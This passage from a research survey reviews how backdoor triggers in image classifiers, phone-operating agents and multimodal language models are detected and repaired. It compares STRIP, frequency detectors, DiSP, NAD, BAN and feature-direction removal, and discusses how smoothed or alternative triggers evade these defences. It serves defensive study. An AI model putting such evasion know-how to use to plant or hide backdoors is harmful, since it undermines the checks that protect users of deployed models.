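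*When the World Lies* (2026) found this problem with a trigger that adds small changes to the image. The study's models predict how a scene will develop, and a planner uses those predictions to choose actions. A version of STRIP that compared the chosen actions across eight overlays had an AUC of 1.00 for a patch but only 0.72 for the additive trigger, because the overlays weakened the trigger's effect on the planner. When the filter compared the model's internal encodings of the images instead, the AUC for the additive trigger was also 1.00. The trigger had therefore survived the overlays, but its effect was easier to detect in the encodings than in the actions. Noise blended faintly into the whole image might cause the same difficulty, while an opaque noisy square is more like the patch.

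The behaviour a backdoor causes can matter as much for detection as the trigger's appearance. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a phone using screenshots and written instructions. When a patch in the corner made the agent click a fixed point, an adapted version of STRIP caught 93.7% of triggered screens, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. It caught at most 16.9% for the other kinds of backdoor. The trigger's colours can't explain this gap, because two of the other backdoors used the same patch. One made the agent type a chosen text, and the other put the patch in a random place and made the agent click on it.

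STRIP also works poorly when a trigger works only on pictures from certain classes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They trained a model to defeat the filter, and the entropies of its clean and triggered images overlapped. But its clean images all had entropies above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, so a defender who looked at clean images alone would have noticed something wrong.

A defense can also repair the image instead of rejecting it. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) divides an image into regions, paints over one region at a time to match its surroundings, and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the method treats the region as part of a trigger and removes it. With a 3-by-3-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 97.17% to 3.30%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.29% to 87.22%. The method did worst against triggers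 that change with the input, which still succeeded 16.34% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5.06%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test a noise patch. A noisy square usually has a visible border, so the program that segments the image could probably outline it. Noise spread over the whole image has no border, and the method skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture. They report an attack success rate of only 6.13% for a blended trigger, but they describe the triggers in that test as 3 by 3 pixels, so the result is little evidence of how the method handles image-wide noise.

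### Why noise can expose a trigger

Some filters examine only the image and don't run the classifier. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) use the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, to rewrite an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual colour changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and the highest frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next.

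Most of a natural picture consists of gradual changes. Its frequency content falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency contributes about a hundredth as much. Independent random pixels behave very differently. Each wave's strength is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and in the usual scaling the squares of the weights add up to 1. If every pixel varies independently with variance σ², the variance of the wave's strength is:

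σ² × (sum of squared weights) = σ²

Noise is as strong at high frequencies, where a natural image has little content, as at low ones. A noisy square has a weaker effect because it covers only part of the image. A 16-pixel square in a 1,024-pixel image contributes on average 1/64 as much as noise over the whole image.

A white square also has some high-frequency content, because its edges are sharp. We can compare it with noise by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives more weight to high frequencies. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a 4-by-4 white square in the corner of a plain mid-grey picture has eight pairs of neighbouring pixels across its edges, each with a difference of 0.5, so its total is 8 × 0.25, or 2. If the square is noise instead, with each pixel equally likely to have any brightness, its edges contribute about 0.67 on average and its 24 internal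 pairs contribute 24 × 1/6, or 4, for a total of about 4.67.

The noise stands out more than twice as much on this measure, but the result depends on the background and the noise. On a black background, the white square's total rises to 8 and the noisy square's to only 6.67. With the narrow spread of grey values that Kalra and colleagues used in their driving experiment, the noisy square's total on mid-grey would be only about 0.8, less than the white square's.

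### Detection rates and false alarms

Zeng and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish clean pictures from altered ones by their frequency patterns. They made the altered pictures by adding white or coloured blocks, random noise, shadows or a faint second picture. The detector requires no access to the suspect classifier and no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. It was tested on triggers that did not appear in its training.

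They report the detector's overall accuracy and the share of triggered images it caught. Half of the test images were clean, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from these two figures. For the white square on traffic signs, the detector classified 90.23% of all images correctly and caught 92.55% of the triggered ones. Its accuracy on clean images was therefore 2 × 90.23 − 92.55 = 87.91%, a false-alarm rate of about 12%. The table gives the miss rate for each trigger, with the false-alarm rate in the last row.

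| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 9.50% | 7.45% | 3.06% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 0.18% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Natural picture as a patch | 0.39% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Blended cartoon | 3.70% | 0.57% | 0% |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | 0.01% | 0% | – |
| Changes to a limited number of pixels | 0% | 0.06% | – |
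| False alarms on clean images | 2.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The plainest trigger, the white square, was the hardest to detect on all three datasets. The Trojan Attack's irregular square was much easier to detect, which fits the argument that complicated colours can expose a trigger. But it probably also covered more of the picture, so its colours may not be the only reason. The test didn't include a small square of random colours. The closest trigger to that was the faint image-wide pattern, which Zeng and colleagues describe as high-frequency by nature, and the detector caught almost all the images containing it.

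The detector had an average detection rate of 98.5%, but it also rejected one in eight ordinary traffic signs, which would make it of little use in a car. False alarms were much more common on a new kind of picture. After training on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.61% of white squares on traffic signs but rejected about 63% of clean signs. Further training with 100 clean signs and altered copies of them reduced the false-alarm rate to about 17%, but the miss rate rose from 0.4% to 4% for white squares and to 54% for the blended cartoon.

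This kind of filter responds to how an image looks, not to what the classifier does with it. Because it is trained to treat added noise as a sign of tampering, it might also reject grainy photographs taken in poor light.

### Smoothed triggers

An attacker can avoid the high frequencies by using a trigger whose colours change gradually. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a smooth pattern optimised to mislead a classifier. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded 97.86% of the time without a detector and 40.97% of the time with the original detector, which missed 44.7% of the images carrying the pattern.

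Simply blurring a complicated trigger was less effective. Zeng and colleagues passed random patches and natural pictures through a filter that removes high frequencies, and tried five of the results as triggers on CIFAR-10. Attack success averaged 75.54%, compared with 97.25% for the optimised pattern. Accuracy on clean pictures was 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for a clean model, and this drop could make a buyer suspicious. Blurring noise removes much of what distinguishes it from its surroundings, so the network may have less to learn from.

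The detector also improved after Zeng and colleagues trained it on their smooth pattern. On traffic signs, its miss rate for that pattern fell to 14.5% and attack success fell to 13.27%, while the published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 13%. On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector caught an average of 89.37% of blurred triggers it had not seen. Training it on a blurred trigger instead worked much less well, because it recognised that trigger but failed on the others.

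A trigger that is hard to detect with one test may be easy to detect with another. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks by their effects on the image, on the network's internal features and on its weights, and found that no family of attacks had small effects on all three. For example, a smooth trigger that passes the frequency test could still be caught by STRIP, because STRIP depends on how the trigger affects the network's output, not on the trigger's texture.

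### A noise patch in a model that writes text

Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a noise patch in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*. Their models take a picture and a question and write an answer by filling in a row of blanks over several steps. The defence, DiSP, rewrites the answers in the poisoned training set and retrains the model on them, instead of checking incoming images. It therefore requires the full training set and control over training.

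DiSP uses the backdoored model to clean its own training data. The model divides each picture into pieces called tokens. For every training picture, DiSP estimates how much blanking each token would change the model's first-step prediction of the whole answer. It then blanks the most influential tokens, 30% of the total in the model used for the noise test, and has the model write a new answer. If a trigger was controlling the original answer, its tokens should be among those removed. The new answer replaces the old one, but the training picture keeps its trigger. Retraining therefore pairs triggered pictures with normal answers, much like unlearning, but the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

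In the test of different triggers, the backdoor made the model begin its answer with a fixed string. The default trigger was a black 20-by-20-pixel patch. Wan and colleagues also tried a patch of noise, patches in all four corners, and a second picture blended over the whole image. The last two columns show the model's score on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMMU score before | MMMU score after |
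|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch | 92.5% | 0.5% | 49.56 | 49.22 |
| Noise patch | 98.5% | 0% | 47.44 | 46.67 |
| Four patches | 95.0% | 0% | 48.67 | 48.89 |
| Blended picture | 93.0% | 0.5% | 48.11 | 47.78 |

Each attack success rate comes from 200 triggered pictures, so the difference between 0.5% and 0% is a single picture. The noise patch gave the attacker no protection, but a difference this small doesn't show that it was easier to remove than the black one. DiSP rejects no pictures, so it has no false-alarm rate. The comparable drawback is any loss of performance on clean pictures, which was less than one point in every case.

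Controls with the black patch suggest that the choice of tokens was essential. When DiSP blanked out random tokens instead, attack success stayed at 88% or more. Removing every poisoned example from the training set and retraining on the rest left attack success at 74.5%. Wan and colleagues don't report these controls for the noise patch.

The noise patch was also no harder to plant than the black patch, with an attack success rate six percentage points higher before treatment. Kalra and colleagues, by contrast, found similar noise less effective than a red patch. Wan and colleagues poisoned a much larger share of the training examples (20%), which may explain the difference.

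### Coloured triggers in training data

A defender who holds the training data can also search it for doctored images before training the final model. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, train very small networks that easily learn a simple trigger but little else. For each label, they take the images that the network classifies most confidently and look for pixels that strongly affect the label yet barely vary from image to image. A fixed patch of noise should fit this description as well as a white square does, because each of its pixels stays the same across images.

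The experiments didn't include random noise, but they did compare a coloured 3-by-3 grid with a white one. With one target label on CIFAR-10, the F1 score for finding doctored images was 99.58% for the coloured grid and 99.65% for the white one. Scores this high mean that misses and false alarms were both rare.

Colour made a large difference when the attacker had poisoned every class. On TinyImageNet, the method's F1 score was 83.91% for the coloured grid and 52.27% for the white one. A rival method, AGPD, did better on the white grid on CIFAR-10, scoring 93.07% compared with 68.28% for the coloured one, although its scores varied a lot between runs. An attacker who chose the coloured grid to evade one method could therefore have made the trigger easier for the other to find. F1 doesn't distinguish missed triggers from clean images wrongly flagged, so the cause of the low scores is unclear.

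## Other triggers left after patching

Most tests of a repaired network check only whether the attacker's own trigger still works. Qiao and colleagues found that a network trained on one trigger responds to a set of patterns, so a repaired network could pass this check and still respond to other patterns. In March 2026, researchers tested this by disabling known triggers and then looking for alternative triggers, which are patterns unlike the attacker's that activate the same backdoor. They found alternatives for all four kinds of trigger they tried, and concluded that removing a trigger does not remove the backdoor.

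### Many patterns, one region

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of internal features, and its last layer computes a score for each label from that list. Write φ(x) for the features of picture x and w for the target label's weights. If a trigger shifts the features by s, the target label's score rises by:

w·(φ(x) + s) − w·φ(x) = w·s

Poisoned training makes this rise large for the attacker's trigger. Triggered pictures cluster in one region of the feature space, away from the clean ones. Since the score depends only on the features, any other change to the picture that shifts them similarly should also produce the target label.

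Many changes can do this, because a network has far fewer features than inputs. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values, and the networks in the March study reduce it to 512 features. The features respond roughly linearly to very small changes in the picture, so at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent changes barely affect them. Adding any of these changes to a trigger gives a different pattern with nearly the same effect.

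The researchers argue that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers. If a trigger still works when slightly distorted, every such distorted copy is also a working trigger. This reasoning is sound, but it guarantees only near copies, and the range of distortions that work can be narrow, as Li and colleagues found when they moved a trigger by a few pixels. The argument also isn't specific to backdoors, because a clean network that confidently recognises a cat will still recognise it after small changes to the picture. Only experiments can show whether very different patterns reach the backdoor's region.

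If triggers work by shifting a picture's features in a particular direction, a repair could be incomplete. Unlearning moves the features of triggered pictures back towards those of clean ones, so the attacker's trigger no longer causes the shift. But the model may still give that direction a large weight for the target label, and another pattern could still push the features along it.

### Success rates after three defences

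The team planted backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The triggers were a white 3-by-3 square, a cartoon blended over the image at 20% strength, a slight warp, and a pattern that a generator network makes separately for each image. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images.

One defence used the attacker's exact trigger to make the network unlearn the backdoor. Another, neural attention distillation (NAD), retrained the network so that its internal attention maps matched those of a clean "teacher" network.

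The last was BAN (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which is designed to work without a recovered pixel pattern. It slightly changes the network's weights in whatever way causes the most errors on clean pictures. These errors are spread over many labels in a clean network but tend to fall on the target label in a backdoored one, which reveals the backdoor. To repair the network, BAN retrains it to label clean pictures correctly despite the changed weights.

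The table gives attack success for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

| Trigger | Original after NAD | Alternative after NAD | Original after BAN | Alternative after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 8.92% | 63.38% | 11.73% | 80.88% |
| Blended cartoon | 7.86% | 79.11% | 9.44% | 87.48% |
| Warp | 10.37% | 68.06% | 8.58% | 81.96% |
| New pattern for each picture | 10.43% | 85.02% | 21.13% | 74.22% |

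Unlearning with the exact trigger also brought the success rates of the first three triggers close to chance, but it did not fully remove the trigger that changes with each picture. The alternative triggers often remained highly effective, especially when they could change the picture more.

More complex triggers gave the attacker no consistent advantage after repair. Averaged over NAD and BAN, alternative triggers worked 72% of the time for the white square and 75% to 83% of the time for the other three backdoors, but each figure seems to come from a single model. Before any repair, the backdoor with a new pattern for each picture was instead the hardest to activate with an alternative trigger, averaging 83% over six models, compared with 95% to 98% for the others. The team did not test noisy squares or irregular patches.

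### Clean networks are easy to fool too

The main objection to these results is that small changes to a picture can also fool networks that have no backdoor. Such changes, called adversarial perturbations, are calculated for a particular picture and network, and they work on most image classifiers not trained to resist them. The alternative triggers in the March study were also calculated separately for each picture, so a high success rate might show only that the repaired network is as vulnerable to such changes as any other network.

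The team does not report searching clean networks for alternative triggers in the same way, which would be the obvious control. They did test pictures carrying the attacker's triggers on clean networks, and the success rate was close to chance. This shows that the original triggers need a backdoor, but not whether the alternative triggers do. They left for future work the search for a single alternative trigger that works on many pictures.

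One of their comparisons strengthens the objection. They also tested the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary perturbations that aimed for the target label without using the backdoor. These changed no colour value by more than 8/255, yet succeeded 98.18% of the time on the white-square model and 99.07% on the warp model. The networks were also fairly weak classifiers. The ResNet-18 with the white-square backdoor labelled only 78.90% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, whereas Qiao and colleagues started from a network of the same depth with 95.0% accuracy.

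The team also retrained networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels. In the white-square model, those triggers still worked 97.70% of the time after retraining, and newly calculated ones worked 97.24%. A fixed trigger is usually much easier to unlearn, as the noisy squares were. The persistence of these triggers looks more like ordinary fragility in the network, which brief retraining rarely fixes.

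The researchers reply that their alternative triggers shift the features in the same direction as the original trigger, and more than ordinary perturbations do. To check that this direction matters, they also moved the features of 100 clean pictures along it. At 60% of the full shift, the average probability of the target label had risen from about 7% to about 90%.

Alignment is a better test than success alone, but it isn't conclusive. A direction that leads to the target label probably includes some of that label's ordinary features, so a perturbation that makes a picture look more like the target class could also align well. The team also describes ordinary perturbations as having similar alignment to their alternative triggers, which weakens the contrast between the two.

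How much the two overlap may depend on the trigger. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) measured ordinary perturbations in transformers, a different family of networks from the ones in the March study. Perturbations that happened to produce the target label tended to follow the backdoor's direction in the middle layers when the trigger was a warp or a reduction in colour levels, but not when it was a BadNets patch. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that tiny changes can imitate a faint trigger but not a clearly visible one. For a patch, reaching the target label is therefore especially weak evidence that a perturbation works through the backdoor.

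### Comparisons with clean networks

Two earlier papers included the missing control. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) repaired models with six defences, then tested them on pictures that carried the attacker's trigger plus one small extra change. This change was the same for every picture and altered no colour value by more than 5% of the full range. The table compares its success on repaired models, averaged over all attacks and defences, with its success on clean models.

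| Network and data | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% |

Repaired models were more vulnerable than clean models in every row, so they probably keep part of the backdoor. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the setting closest to the March study's results table, most of the attack success also occurred in clean models. The gap between repaired and clean models was much larger on TinyImageNet.

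Some of the repairs had also failed to remove the original triggers, which makes the gaps look larger. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven original triggers on CIFAR-10 with success rates above 97%. Four other defences reduced the original triggers' success rates to below 7% on average. In models repaired with those four, the extra change worked 92% of the time, still seven percentage points more than in clean models.

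Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of a backdoor remains inside a network. They compared the activity of the backdoor neurons in the repaired model D, the original backdoored model A and a clean model C. With S for the similarity between two models in a layer, the score for that layer is:

(S(D,A) − S(C,A)) / (1 − S(C,A))

The score, averaged over all layers, is 1 for the untreated model and 0 for the clean one. It stayed high for many repaired models in which the original trigger almost never worked. For most attacks, models with higher scores were also easier to fool. However, a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while a clean model is presumably trained separately, so some of the similarity may come from this shared origin rather than the backdoor.

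The clearest evidence that alternative triggers can depend on a backdoor comes from unrepaired networks. Sun and colleagues asked people with only basic knowledge of machine learning to cut patches out of altered pictures and use them as triggers. In tests on classifiers from TrojAI's practice round, the patches worked 97% of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones. Each patch was applied to many pictures, so these results avoid both weaknesses of the March study.

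### How long a repair lasts

A repair can also fail because the original trigger starts working again. This could happen if someone retrains a repaired model on new data that includes a few poisoned images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested several defences this way in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained repaired models for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. Models repaired with two of the best defences, one based on pruning and one on retraining, regained average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%. Clean models barely learned the backdoor from so few examples.

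Unlearning with the attacker's exact trigger was much more durable. In ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced average attack success to 1.34%, and the new poisoning raised this only to 2.22%. Unlearning with triggers from a recent recovery method was less durable, which Min and colleagues attribute to the method not recovering all of the backdoor's features.

To see why, they blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from. After most defences, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. After unlearning with the exact trigger, it was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. Unlearning with the exact trigger had evidently moved the network further from its backdoored state.

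This may still be consistent with the March study, in which even the exact trigger was not enough. Min and colleagues tested whether the same trigger could return, while the March study tested whether different patterns worked. Unlearning could permanently disable the attacker's trigger and still leave other patterns that reach the target label. Without a clean control, the March study can't show how many of those patterns come from the backdoor.

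Min and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary fragility, because the changes they first found to revive a backdoor also fooled clean models. After they corrected for this, the changes raised attack success in repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on clean ones. The changes worked only on pictures that already carried the original trigger, so the backdoor that remained after repair was mainly useful to someone who knew that trigger.

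Inexact recovery is therefore only part of the problem with complex triggers. A perfect copy of a noisy square would probably give a more durable repair than a rough one, but other patterns might still activate the backdoor. Existing tests of noisy squares don't cover either risk, because Wang and colleagues measured attack success only with the attacker's own squares and only immediately after retraining.

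A defender may be able to make up for an inexact trigger by retraining differently. Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimization, which uses recovered triggers but calculates each correction on a network slightly closer to the backdoored one:

W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

Here W₀ is the backdoored model's weights, W is the current weights, and ρ sets the size of the step back. The backdoor is stronger after this step, so the corrections push the network further away from it. In the same CIFAR-10 models, average attack success was 2.24% after repair and 4.55% after new poisoning, close to the results with the exact trigger. On TinyImageNet, it rose from 1.56% after repair to 7.48% after new poisoning.

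### Repairing the features

If the backdoor is a direction in feature space, a defender could try to remove that direction instead of unlearning a pattern. Karayalçin and colleagues did this in 33 vision transformers. They averaged the difference between the features of triggered and clean versions of the same pictures, scaled it to a length of 1 to get a direction r, and changed the weights W that write to the network's main stream of features:

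W_new = W − r·rᵀ·W

After this change, those weights can no longer add anything along r. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. The experiments tested only the original triggers, so it is unclear whether other triggers would still have worked. The method needs the trigger to find the direction, so a defender would first have to recover the trigger.

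They also designed a check that needs neither the trigger nor any images, and looks for unusually strong links between the early layers and one label. It easily detected triggers that warp the image or reduce its colour levels, but failed on patches. Searches for a fixed pixel pattern work better on patches than on those other triggers. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a method for recovering triggers in feature space could miss a BadNets patch, because the patch's features were hard to separate from ordinary ones. So a trigger that is simple in pixels can be harder to find inside the network than a more complex one.

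Work on other kinds of models gives some support for repairing features. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) presents OrthoPurify, a method for models that process both images and text. When a model repaired this way was poisoned again, attack success rose much more slowly than it did after pruning, which as few as 50 poisoned examples could undo. But the backdoor's direction may overlap with directions that the model needs. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that deleting the backdoor's direction in language models also weakened their refusal of harmful requests, so its method has to protect the directions involved in refusal.

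The best repair may also depend on how much of the picture the trigger covers. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) recommends recovering and unlearning compact triggers, but says that brief retraining on clean pictures is enough for most image-wide ones, because they rely on features that clean pictures also use. But clean retraining alone only slightly weakened the blended noise trigger in the CLIP classifiers.

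Removing one trigger can weaken others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training a language model to ignore one backdoor could remove several others. This may depend on the triggers sharing a target label, as it seemed to for Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses trigger.
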